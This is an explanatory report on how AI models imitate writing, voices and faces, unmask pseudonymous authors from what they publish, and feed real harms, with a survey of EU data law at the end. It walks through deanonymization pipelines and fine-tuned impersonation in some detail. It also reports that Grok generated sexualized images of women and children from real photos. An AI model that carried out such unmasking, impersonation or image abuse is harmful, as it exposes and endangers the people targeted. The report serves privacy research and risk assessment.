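Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well prompted language models could imitate 400 everyday writers of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. Each model received five texts by one writer and a summary of a sixth, and had to write the sixth. A program trained to recognize shared authorship then compared the result with the original. Depending on the model, the program attributed 95 to 97% of the imitated news articles and 96 to 97% of the emails to the right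 writer, but only 50 to 66% of the forum posts and 17 to 21% of the blog posts.

Imitation explains less of the high figures than it seems to. Models that saw the summary but no examples still passed in 93 to 94% of news articles and about 85% of emails, probably because such texts are conventional and the summary supplied the content. Using ten examples instead of two made little difference. The imitations also tended to keep a language model's generic tone, and a commercial AI detector caught most of them.

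Newer models did no better on a stricter test. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) used the 100 Amazon reviewers with the most consistent style out of more than 2,000, which should have made the task easier. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words, and wrote a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if a program scored it as close to the real reviews as two texts by the same author usually are. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in 1.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 32.5%.

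Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, 743 of its sentences matched sentences in the reviews it had read, whereas two sets of real reviews by the same people shared only 58. Telling it not to copy reduced the matches only to 690. Gupta and Ishihara reasonably refuse to call this imitation of style, but a forger may not care, since a recipient who has never read the reviews would see phrases that the person really uses.

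Writers with steady habits were easier to imitate, while an unusual style made no reliable difference. Mara's consistent professional tone may therefore offer her little protection. These rates also come from models available in January 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### Why readers preferred imitations of famous authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They had graduate-level creative writers and AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors. 28 expert readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing which were written by AI.

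When the models worked from a prompt with 20 excerpts, the experts strongly preferred the imitations written by people. The odds ratio for style was 0.16, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers mean a preference for the human writing. General readers had no clear preference on style. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, at a median cost of $81 per author. After fine-tuning, experts had a 74% chance of choosing the AI passage as closer to the author's style, and general readers had an 80% chance. A detector that had caught 97% of the prompted passages caught 3% of the fine-tuned ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers.

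The findings conflict less than they seem to, because they largely agree on prompting. The experts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study also rejected prompted imitations, even of writers whose books may well have been in the models' original training data. The successful imitations came from fine-tuning, which neither Wang and colleagues nor Gupta and Ishihara tried.

The judges also had different tasks. A verification program checks whether one person wrote both texts, and small habits of wording can decide the result. Chakrabarty and colleagues' readers chose the better of two imitations, so an AI passage could win even if it would not pass as the author's own. A novelist also leaves several books to train on, while Mara has published only a profile and some forum posts. The size of the 30 authors' collections made no visible difference, but even the smallest was far larger than hers.

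The computing needed is unlikely to stop anyone from copying a face or a way of writing. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that approximates the effect of fine-tuning without changing the model, using less than 7% of the computation. On a standard measure of word overlap with an author's real paper titles, the method scored 0.44, compared with 0.46 for fine-tuning and 0.37 for prompting.

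### Fooling people who know the writer

Fine-tuning also works on ordinary people if there is enough of their writing. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built chat imitations of 12 people and had 114 of their friends, relatives and acquaintances text with either the imitation or the real person for three minutes. Participants judged the best fine-tuned model, which could also look up facts in the person's old messages, to be the real person in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best prompted model and 71% for the real people. A small model fine-tuned on 500 examples, at a computing cost of under $5, matched the best prompted model.

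Friends and siblings who rarely texted with the person were also easy to fool, which matters for Mara, whose patients know her mainly face to face. Questions about current events or about where the person was at that moment reliably exposed the imitations. A model with web search could now answer questions about current events, but not about where the person was.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which friends of one researcher chatted with the researcher and an imitation at the same time. The imitation drew on ten years of private messages. Friends picked the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to rule out guessing. The imitation won 7 of 10 rounds against another friend pretending to be the researcher, which is also too small a sample to be conclusive.

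Both studies used private messages, which a stranger cannot simply download. Someone who breaks into an email or chat account gets them all at once, along with the facts they contain.

### Voice, face and writing compared

| | Sample needed | Who is fooled | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | About 10 seconds of clear speech | Most strangers, who usually take a clone for the same speaker | Strong accents, unusual voices, long unscripted talk |
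| Face and body | One photo for a picture or short video; a few dozen for a closer likeness | Strangers, and often people who know the face | Unseen angles, small faces, repeated edits, the person's own gestures and gait |
| Writing, with samples in the prompt | A few pages, with little gain from more | General readers, but seldom software that compares authors | Informal style, the generic tone of the model |
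| Writing, with fine-tuning | From about 500 private messages to an author's complete works | Expert readers of short literary passages; acquaintances in fewer than half of short chats | Sudden changes of topic, facts about the present moment |

A model probably needs a larger sample to copy someone's writing than to copy their face or voice, because each page contains little that is personal. All the speech in a recording and every part of a portrait come from the person being copied, but most of the few hundred word choices on a page are ones anybody would have made. An email moving an appointment to Thursday contains even fewer personal choices, so a forger has little to get right.

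## What can models work out about a person from what they publish?

A model needs a sample of a voice or face to copy it, but it can infer traits, such as where someone lives or how they vote, from almost anything that person has published. It can also use this material to find the name behind an anonymous account. Inferred traits narrow the search for the name, and finding the name links everything in the account to a known person.

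### How harmless facts add up

Suppose Mara's country has 60,000 physiotherapists. Over three years of forum posts she mentions that she works for herself (true of one in 5), that she lives in a particular county (one in 50), that she qualified in a particular year (one in 30) and that she had another career first (one in 10). The figures are invented, but the method is general. The number of physiotherapists who would fit all four facts by chance is

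60,000 × 1/5 × 1/50 × 1/30 × 1/10 = 0.8

Mara had no reason to hide any of the four facts, yet on average fewer than one other physiotherapist would fit all of them. A fifth detail that applies to one in ten would cut that average to 0.08. The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, which real ones seldom are, so the true number could be higher.

Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both the site's largest film community and a smaller one, treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts, and tried to match them using only the films mentioned in each. When they set the method so that 90% of its matches were correct, it matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both communities and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

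AI agents can sometimes identify people from text even after their names are removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, without naming them, and asked AI agents with web search who was speaking. The best agents named the right person in 47 to 48% of cases. Wen and Li then masked the remaining names, such as those of places and organizations, in 143 interviews that at least one agent had solved. At least one agent still identified the speaker in 85.3% of these, from clues in ordinary wording, such as a job description combined with a project and a time span.

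Those interviewees had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so they were easier to find than most people. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate is probably closer to an ordinary participant's risk, but there was no list of true names, so nobody knows how many matches they missed.

Identifying a person also links the rest of the material to their name. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' search histories without their names. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) chose 40 of these histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded any in which users had searched for their own names. An agent with web access named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public records. This linked searches about illness, lawsuits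 and debt to named people.

### Traits that nobody stated

According to Lermen and colleagues, Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from online text with high accuracy. Later systems automated this work. One of them, AutoProfiler, described in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), divides the work among four cooperating agents and gets 85 to 92% of attributes right. Given more of a person's activity, AutoProfiler inferred more about them and narrowed down which LinkedIn profiles could be theirs.

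Beliefs can show in posts about something else. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models reliably identified people's political alignment from forum discussions that were not about politics, though related topics gave better predictions. Health may need no inference from the wording at all. When Lermen and colleagues had a model sort Reddit comments, their instructions treated a first post in a diabetes community as information about the writer's health, whatever the post said. (How the law treats such inferred facts is a matter for the section on sensitive data.)

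These guesses can be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on writing whose style was unusual for the writer's age. The models misjudged the age, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. People who write unusually for their age, class or country may therefore be harder to profile, but also more likely to be profiled wrongly.

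Photos give away location in a similar way. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 located privacy-sensitive photos much more accurately than people without special training, and that hints about the context improved the results further. *GEO-Detective* (2025) presents an agent built for the task, which did better on difficult photos and more than halved the share for which it gave no answer. Deleting the coordinates that a phone may store in a photo file doesn't prevent this, since the model works from what the picture shows. In Mara's case, the town on her profile would give the model context for locating the view from her window.

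### Precision and recall

Studies of deanonymization report two numbers. Precision is the share of the names a program gives that are correct. Recall is the share of the people it could have found that it names correctly. If a program looks at ten anonymous accounts, names the owners of five and gets four right, its precision is 4/5, or 80%, and its recall is 4/10, or 40%. A more cautious version might name only two owners and get both right, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%.

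Either number can look impressive alone, so researchers often fix the precision, typically at 90% or 99%, and compare the recall of different methods. In the Hacker News test described earlier, the agent offered a name for 251 of the 338 accounts and got 226 right, so its precision was 90% and its recall 67%.

### From an account to a name

In that test, Lermen and colleagues gave the agent only a summary of each user's posts, and it checked its candidates against that summary. People in two smaller Reddit groups were harder to identify. Among 25 academics, the agent named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly, and among 36 people who had asked for career advice, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. The researchers think the career posts contained too much general talk about software engineering and too few mentions of employers or projects.

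The researchers also tried the agent on 33 scientists who had been promised some anonymity. All had described past research in a set of 125 interviews about scientists' use of AI, which Anthropic had published after redacting some details. The agent proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and judged nine correct, while the transcripts contradicted the other two. Nobody outside Anthropic can check those judgments against the real names, so the result is less certain than the Hacker News one, but the targets were more realistic.

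### Matching two databases

An attacker may also start from a known person and look for their pseudonymous account. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find the owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The process has four stages:

1. A language model reads each person's posts and writes a short profile of their work, location and interests.
2. Another model turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar profiles. The program keeps the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
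3. A language model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the program reports only matches above a threshold. Raising the threshold raises precision and lowers recall.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, without language models for matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
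| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The earlier method comes from a 2008 attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. It compares listed attributes, such as employers and cities, and gives rare ones more weight. Its 0.1% reflects the data as much as the method, because forum posts do not come as lists of attributes. When Ko and colleagues repeated the original Netflix task, with 1,000 users and eight known ratings per target, the earlier method and two AI agents all succeeded at least 97% of the time. With only two ratings, GPT-5 reached 79.2%, the earlier method 56.0 to 60.2% and Claude 4.5 53.3%. The largest gain from language models is therefore on unstructured material, which is what most people publish.

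A larger pool makes matching harder because more strangers fit the clues by accident. If a set of clues fits one person in 10,000, a pool of 1,000 will contain about 0.1 accidental matches and a pool of a million about 100. For the LinkedIn test, Lermen and colleagues fitted this line to recall at 90% precision, where *N* is the number of accounts in the pool:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*

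Measured recall was 68.3% with a pool of 1,000 accounts and 55.2% with 89,000. The line fitted to the results falls about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool. Extending it gives about 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million, but nobody has tested pools of that size.

In the LinkedIn test every person had an account to find, which real attackers cannot count on. Suppose a program looks for the accounts of 1,000 people. It finds the right account for half of those who have one and a wrong account for 5% of them, and it also picks an account for 5% of those who have none. If all 1,000 have accounts, it gets 500 right and 50 wrong, a precision of 91%. If only 100 have accounts, it gets 50 right and 5 + 45 wrong, a precision of 50%. In general,

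precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

where π is the share of people who have an account in the pool, *T* and *M* are the shares of those people whom the program matches correctly and wrongly, and *F* is the share of the others for whom it picks an account anyway. An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part and matched the parts. Even if only one user in 10,000 had a match to find, they calculated, a strict threshold would still give about 9% recall at 90% precision.

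Lermen and colleagues say that their recall figures may be too high for real targets, partly because of the Hacker News users' openness, mentioned earlier, and partly because two halves of one Reddit history are more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart. The models may also have seen many of the posts in training, although memory alone would not explain why giving them more time to reason helped. The researchers expect wrong guesses to be no more common among ordinary users, but precision would still fall if right guesses became rarer and wrong ones did not. The paper also gives two figures for what looks like the same result, with recall at 99% precision of 33.0% in its experiment on pool size and 45.1% in its main comparison.

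### Recognizing the writer

The methods so far rely mostly on what people say. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tried to find texts by the same author mainly by writing style. An embedding search narrows tens of thousands of texts to 2,000. A language model then compares the target text with groups of ten, keeps the two likeliest matches from each, and repeats this until at most 20 texts remain. The researchers repeat this process five times with new groups and add up the scores, so that one bad comparison does not permanently eliminate the right text.

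In one study, researchers searched 147,367 anonymous peer reviews from a machine learning conference. Nine reviewers supplied 25 of their own reviews and reported which of the results they had written. For 11 of the 25 (44%), the top 20 results included another review by the same person, compared with about 0.13% for random picks, though 25 reviews is a small sample. The rate was 94% for blog posts and 88% for emails, but those tests were easier because each blogger had nine other posts to find and each email writer had 49, and finding one was enough. The search returns a shortlist of texts, so it yields a name only if the writer signed one of them.

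Newer models can sometimes identify a writer without a search. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts with no web access and no list of candidates. It named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 unpublished conference reviews and the username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. It did better with writers whose work it had probably seen more of in training. It recognized 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same community over the past year, and 2% of comments by users with none. Answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were right 87% of the time, so an attacker can tell which ones to trust.

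### What links Mara's forum account to her profile

Mara posts too little for a model to recognize her writing from memory. Her profile is short and formal while her forum posts are chatty, so comparing their styles would probably give weak evidence that the same person wrote both. The facts she shares are a bigger problem. Her networking profile lists where and when she qualified, her previous career, her employers and the town where she practices. Her posts may mention the same things in passing, along with a course she attended or a week when roadworks kept patients away. Her clips add more facts, since software can transcribe what she says.

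Someone who starts from Mara's name has a further advantage, because the forum is for self-employed clinicians and its members already share her line of work. It may have a few thousand members, far fewer than the 89,000 accounts in the LinkedIn test. But the film experiment suggests that a single shared detail is seldom enough to confirm a match, and Mara may have shared only one or two. Lermen and colleagues suggest that people ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. Mara should ask this about her posts and profile together.

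A successful link may also expose other people, because a patient who reads Mara's posts about difficult clients could recognize himself. If the program picks the wrong physiotherapist, it attributes Mara's back pain and her opinions of her clients to that person.

### Could a skilled investigator always have done this?

A human investigator could already do much of this, but the time it took limited how many people they could check. The agent that Lermen and colleagues used on the interviews with scientists took minutes per person instead of hours. Suppose Mara's forum has 5,000 members and an investigator needs four hours for each. Checking everyone would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. At $1 to $4 per profile, an agent could do it for $5,000 to $20,000. An attacker could therefore check Mara along with everyone else on the forum, without having a reason to single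 her out.

The evidence that models also do better than people is thinner. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), a model picked a paper's author from five candidates 42% of the time, using only the title and abstract, while human participants managed 11%. Random picking would give 20%, so the human result is a poor guide to what a skilled investigator could do. The photo study compared o3 with non-experts, so it has the same limitation. Fable 5.2 named the writer of a single unsigned review without a list of candidates, and it is harder to imagine a person doing that thousands of times.

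Automated identification still makes mistakes, and checking each name by hand would bring back some of the work it saves. Someone who wants to expose one particular person has to do that checking, but someone sending threats to every name on a list can skip it and accept that some will reach the wrong people.

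## What harm has been done with material people published themselves?

People have used copied voices and faces to steal money, make fake nude images of strangers on social media, attribute racist remarks to a school principal and sell products. Records of these cases usually describe the victim and the damage but seldom identify the recording or photo that was copied. The evidence that attackers use material people published themselves is strongest for photos. For voices, a published recording is sometimes the likely source and sometimes only one possibility.

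### A catalog of voice incidents

In April 2026, researchers at Penn State and two other universities published *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, which sorts the risks of generated speech into types. They searched four public databases by keyword. Two of these collect AI incidents, and the others belong to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The researchers read all 734 incidents they found and kept the 569 that involved a generated voice and affected somebody. By their count, 235 affected the general public, 150 high-profile people such as politicians, 112 celebrities and 61 voice actors. The breakdown is approximate, because these numbers add up to only 558 and 29 of the voice actors' cases are also counted among the celebrities'.

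Because databases miss unreported incidents, the researchers also asked people directly. In six weeks, 187 people in the United States submitted 1,067 reports. They included 96 voice actors, 71 members of the general public and 20 celebrities or other high-profile people. The researchers added 2,221 posts and comments from Reddit.

Two researchers then labeled the risks in this material. Both labeled the same fifth of each collection, with good agreement (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they split the rest. They listed 82 specific risks, such as identity fraud in hiring, in six broad groups: privacy and safety, security and espionage, false information, individual rights and labor, platform governance, and psychological and social harm.

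The researchers state that their list does not measure how common or severe these harms are. Not all of the 1,067 reports describe actual events, because participants could also report suspicions and fears. One YouTuber, for example, had experienced no misuse but expected somebody to use the copied voice in connection with child abuse material. Since half the participants were voice actors, the reports also cannot show how often these harms happen to people in other occupations.

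### Why lesser-known professionals may be worse off

The V.O.I.C.E paper argues that attackers prefer people whose voices are useful and who cannot resist much. Politicians and celebrities are easy to impersonate because a great deal of their audio is online, along with their names, faces and life stories. But celebrities also have lawyers who can demand removal and journalists who will report the fake, while other people have to rely on the platforms' complaint systems.

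Voice actors are in between. Their voices are widely available, but often under a character's name, so the main danger is that their recordings could be used to train a voice-cloning system. The lawsuit against the startup Lovo, covered in the section on rights, involves such a claim. One actor told the researchers that a game company had cloned her voice to fix faulty lines instead of hiring her to record them again.

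Harassers have also attacked voice actors directly. They cloned actors' voices with ElevenLabs, using public audio from sources such as podcasts, streams and games, and posted videos on X, formerly Twitter, that combined home addresses with racist abuse. This is one of the few voice cases in which the source was clearly public, although a game's publisher, not the actor, puts the game recordings online. One victim deleted their X account, a loss for people who find work through such accounts. Erica Lindbeck, who voices a character in the game *Persona 5*, also deleted hers after somebody imitated her voice in a video of the character singing. The video was taken down at her request, but harassment followed anyway.

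The argument about resistance is plausible, but the study does not compare how celebrities and lesser-known people fared after similar attacks. The researchers also write that harm grows with the hours of audio a person has online, a stronger claim than their stated limitations allow. Famous people may appear often in such databases partly because journalists write about them. The researchers also describe scam calls made to record the person who answers, so having little audio online does not guarantee safety.

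Mara has published her voice together with her name, face and career history, as a celebrity would, but like most private individuals she has no lawyer or publicist to call.

### Calls from a relative or a boss

In a distress scam, also called a grandparent scam, a caller pretends to be a relative in an emergency and asks for money. In a similar scam aimed at businesses, a caller poses as an executive and tells an employee to make a payment. The FBI counts these cases as business email compromise, the same category it uses for forged emails. A cloned voice can make either call more convincing.

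The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) includes separate figures for complaints that mention AI.

| Type of complaint, 2025 | All complaints | Mentioning AI | All losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.65 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3.05 billion | $30 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud, including distress scams | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19 million |
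| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798 million | $7 million |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | $122 million | $3 million |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | $28 million | $1.4 million |
| All complaints, including other types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.88 billion | $893 million |

Complaints that mention AI made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the losses. The true share of AI-assisted fraud could well be higher, because the FBI notes that many victims do not realize AI was involved. But the category also includes fake profiles and chat messages written by language models, so it is a poor measure of cloned voices. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to distress scams, and the FBI does not make clear whether all of those calls involved AI. Even if they did, that would be about $1 of every $4,000 in total reported losses.

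The average loss from business email compromise was about $224,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $123,000 overall. Cloned voices may help criminals steal larger sums, or companies may investigate large losses more thoroughly and so be more likely to discover how the fraud worked.

The FTC's figures are even less specific, because its announcement does not separate cases that involved AI. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020 (FTC, 2026). Many of these scams imitate an institution, so they don't need anyone's voice or face. The costliest ones often begin with a fake bank security alert. Reports of government impostors rose 40%, which the FTC attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls.

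Neither agency's total covers all fraud. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* said reported losses are a fraction of actual losses. The FTC's database collects reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's would probably count some victims twice.

Many of the larger totals quoted for deepfake fraud come from companies that sell protection against it and benefit if the threat looks large. The security company Kaspersky, for example, reported that criminals pay $300 to $20,000 per minute for high-quality fake video or audio. Those prices may be accurate for the underground market it studied, but ordinary companies also sell voice cloning openly online.

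Individual cases seldom show where the voice came from. The V.O.I.C.E researchers mention criminals who used synthetic executive voices to authorize transfers of more than $35 million, but do not identify the recordings used. They give more detail about an attempt to deceive Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee. After an email, he joined a live video call with somebody who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, a Ukrainian diplomat he knew. He became suspicious only when the caller asked politically charged questions about US elections. Kuleba had appeared in many broadcasts, so the impersonators did not need private recordings, but other people had published most of those broadcasts.

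In the study, a public servant described fake calls that had become convincing over five years and had made the participant's wife panic several times. The participant blamed having a voice and face "everywhere on the internet". That is a reasonable guess, but nobody traced the source recordings. A scammer could also use a voicemail greeting, a video posted by a relative or a recording of an earlier call.

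### Undressing people in their own photos

On New Year's Eve 2025, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo on X that her fiancé had taken of her in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day, other users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to put her in a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but pictures of her nearly naked were soon circulating on the site. When she protested, others asked for even more explicit versions, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026).

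Software for undressing people in photos had existed for years, but mostly on obscure sites, and using it usually took some effort or money. On X, a user could ask Grok to do it by replying to somebody's photo, and the result appeared in public. Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, most of them aimed at young women, in a ten-minute period on January 2, 2026. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more.

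Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. For their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, they ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

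The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Elon Musk had sued over earlier research on X, examined a random sample of 20,000 images. It judged about 65% to be sexualized, which suggests about three million in all. Its definition was broader and included men and children, as well as anyone in swimwear or underwear. It found 101 sexualized images of children in the sample, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the total over the 11 days as 4.6 million images. The calculation is

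101 / 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

The sample contained only 101 cases, so by chance alone the real number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging a person's age from a picture adds further uncertainty.

These totals describe how the images looked, not how many began with a real person's photo or who had posted it. Other evidence suggests that the women's own posts were a common source. The Guardian reported on a sample of about 500 posts in which nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, and some of the requests were replies to women's selfies. AI Forensics (2026) found that 95.3% of a sample of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok were replies to another post. However, that sample covered every kind of request, and even when the reply was to a photo, someone other than its subject may have uploaded it.

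Conger and colleagues found that some of the women in the altered images were well-known influencers, musicians or actresses, while others appeared to be ordinary users. On January 8, X limited image creation to paying users, and the following week it announced that its Grok account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. The separate Grok app and website still allowed sexual images at that time. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case in January, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which was still open in mid-October. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that the European Commission had not decided its own case by early December. She points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law mentioned Grok.

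Voices can also end up in sexual material. A voice actor told the V.O.I.C.E researchers that people who modify games had used an AI copy of the actor's voice to make characters perform pornography. The actor had recorded the original lines for a game, not for self-promotion.

Official figures are a poor guide to this harm. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images. But these cases often involve real images that the victim sent, and sometimes the criminal only claims to have an image. Most of the women whose photos Grok altered would not appear in such figures, since nobody demanded anything from them.

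### Remarks that a principal never made

On January 17, 2024, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that one of the Instagram accounts that shared it had 261,000 followers. Eiswert told detectives that the recording was AI-generated and that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, was probably responsible. Meanwhile, Eiswert received threats of violence, according to the local television station WMAR.

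In April 2024, police accused Darien of faking the voice in response to conversations about his poor work performance, according to Fortune (2024). A year later, he accepted a plea deal for disrupting school operations and received four months in jail. Newsday reported that it was an Alford plea, in which he acknowledged the evidence against him without directly admitting guilt. Eiswert, by then no longer the school's principal, settled a lawsuit against the school system and Darien, according to The Baltimore Banner.

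It is unclear where the sample of Eiswert's voice came from. It could have come from any videos the school posted, but a colleague could also have recorded him in a meeting or kept a voice message, so removing every public recording of him might not have protected him. The case is strong evidence of the harm a faked recording can do to an ordinary professional, but weak evidence about the danger of publishing one's voice.

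The fake also relied on little besides the voice. Because the remarks were supposedly private, the lack of witnesses or video did not make them less believable, and people would expect a guilty man to deny them. The same uncertainty helps people who really did say something shameful and claim that the recording is fake, which V.O.I.C.E calls the "liar's dividend".

No official statistics track fabricated statements. The FBI's 763 harassment and stalking complaints that mention AI may include some, but they also cover many other kinds of abuse, and a victim like Eiswert may go to the local police instead of the FBI.

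### Endorsements that nobody gave

Scammers have used AI tools from HeyGen and ElevenLabs to make videos in which female content creators, including Michel Janse and Olga Loiek, appeared to promote products and messages they had never endorsed. The cases collected by the V.O.I.C.E researchers spanned several platforms and countries, including the United States, Ukraine, China and Russia. Because these women publish videos of themselves for a living, the scammers very probably used those videos, although the researchers do not say which ones.

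The same study describes YouTube channels that published invented news segments with the face and voice of the Indian journalist Ravish Kumar, and a fake recording in which the footballer Lionel Messi endorsed Javier Milei for president of Argentina. Broadcasters and fans have published so much material about people this famous that impersonators hardly need what the celebrities posted themselves.

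False endorsements probably cost victims the most in investment fraud. The FBI describes fake investment clubs that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, company heads or other trusted figures. But the $632 million in AI-related investment losses also includes frauds that used AI only to write the messages, and the FBI gives no separate figure for fake endorsements. Some fake endorsements would work without AI, since an advertisement can put an invented quotation next to a copied photo.

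These losses fall on the people who believe the advertisement. The person whose face appears in it may lose no money and so may never file a complaint, but has to persuade followers or patients that the video is false, which can take a long time. The V.O.I.C.E researchers list a case involving a doctor, Jim Mann, and the diabetes drug metformin as an example of fakes that many people see before anyone checks them. They add that when one platform removes a fake, copies often remain on others.

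## When does the law count published personal data as sensitive?

European law treats nearly everything Mara publishes as personal data but very little of it as sensitive. Publishing a photo or clip doesn't let others use it however they like or give it extra protection. Whether it counts as sensitive depends mostly on what it reveals and what somebody does with it afterwards. Several US states instead exempt much of what people publish from their rules. Legislators wrote most of these laws before a few seconds of speech were enough to copy a voice, and the laws fit cloning badly.

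### Personal data and special categories

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if it is public, trivial or false. That includes Mara's headshot, her clips and her list of employers.

Her forum posts may qualify too, even without her name on them. The law treats a person as identifiable if they can be identified by means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use. The EU Court of Justice excludes means that would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) restates this test in a draft passage. A post's legal status can therefore change as technology does. An AI agent may now be able to identify Mara for a few dollars, which makes it harder to argue that her posts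 are anonymous.

Article 9 gives stricter protection to "special categories" of personal data. These include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, along with genetic data, health data, data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to uniquely identify a person. To use ordinary personal data, a company needs one of six legal grounds. One of these is a "legitimate interest", such as preventing fraud, that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Article 9 bans the use of special category data unless the company also meets one of ten exceptions, such as explicit consent.

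Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing", concern a person's physical or behavioral characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Under Recital 51, a photo is biometric data only when somebody processes it by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but are not binding.

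### From headshot to clone

Suppose Mara practices in the EU. The classification of her material can change at each step between her booking page and a fake.

| Step | Headshot | Exercise clips |
|---|---|---|
| Mara posts them | Ordinary personal data | Ordinary, unless she talks about somebody's health |
| A company scrapes them | Still ordinary, until the company measures her face to recognize her | Still ordinary, with the same limit for her voice |
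| A program computes an embedding | Biometric if the numbers can identify her; special category only if identifying people is the purpose | The same |
| A model generates a fake | Personal data about her; special category if the fake seems to reveal a sensitive trait | The same |

The first row is less clear-cut than it looks. Article 9 covers data "revealing" religion, health or ethnic origin, and a headshot can show a headscarf, a hearing aid or skin color. Recital 51 suggests that a photo does not fall under Article 9 just because someone could infer such things from it. A program that sorted thousands of headshots by apparent ethnicity would be different, because its purpose would be to reveal ethnic origin.

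Scraping, the automatic bulk copying of pages, is a form of processing, so a scraper needs its own legal ground even when the pages are public. Scraping becomes more serious when the company also measures faces. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photos from the web and computed a numerical template of each face so that clients could search for a person by photo. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, after authorities in Italy, France and Greece each fined it €20 million. Most of the photos were public and, on their own, ordinary personal data, but Clearview used the templates, which were biometric data, to identify people.

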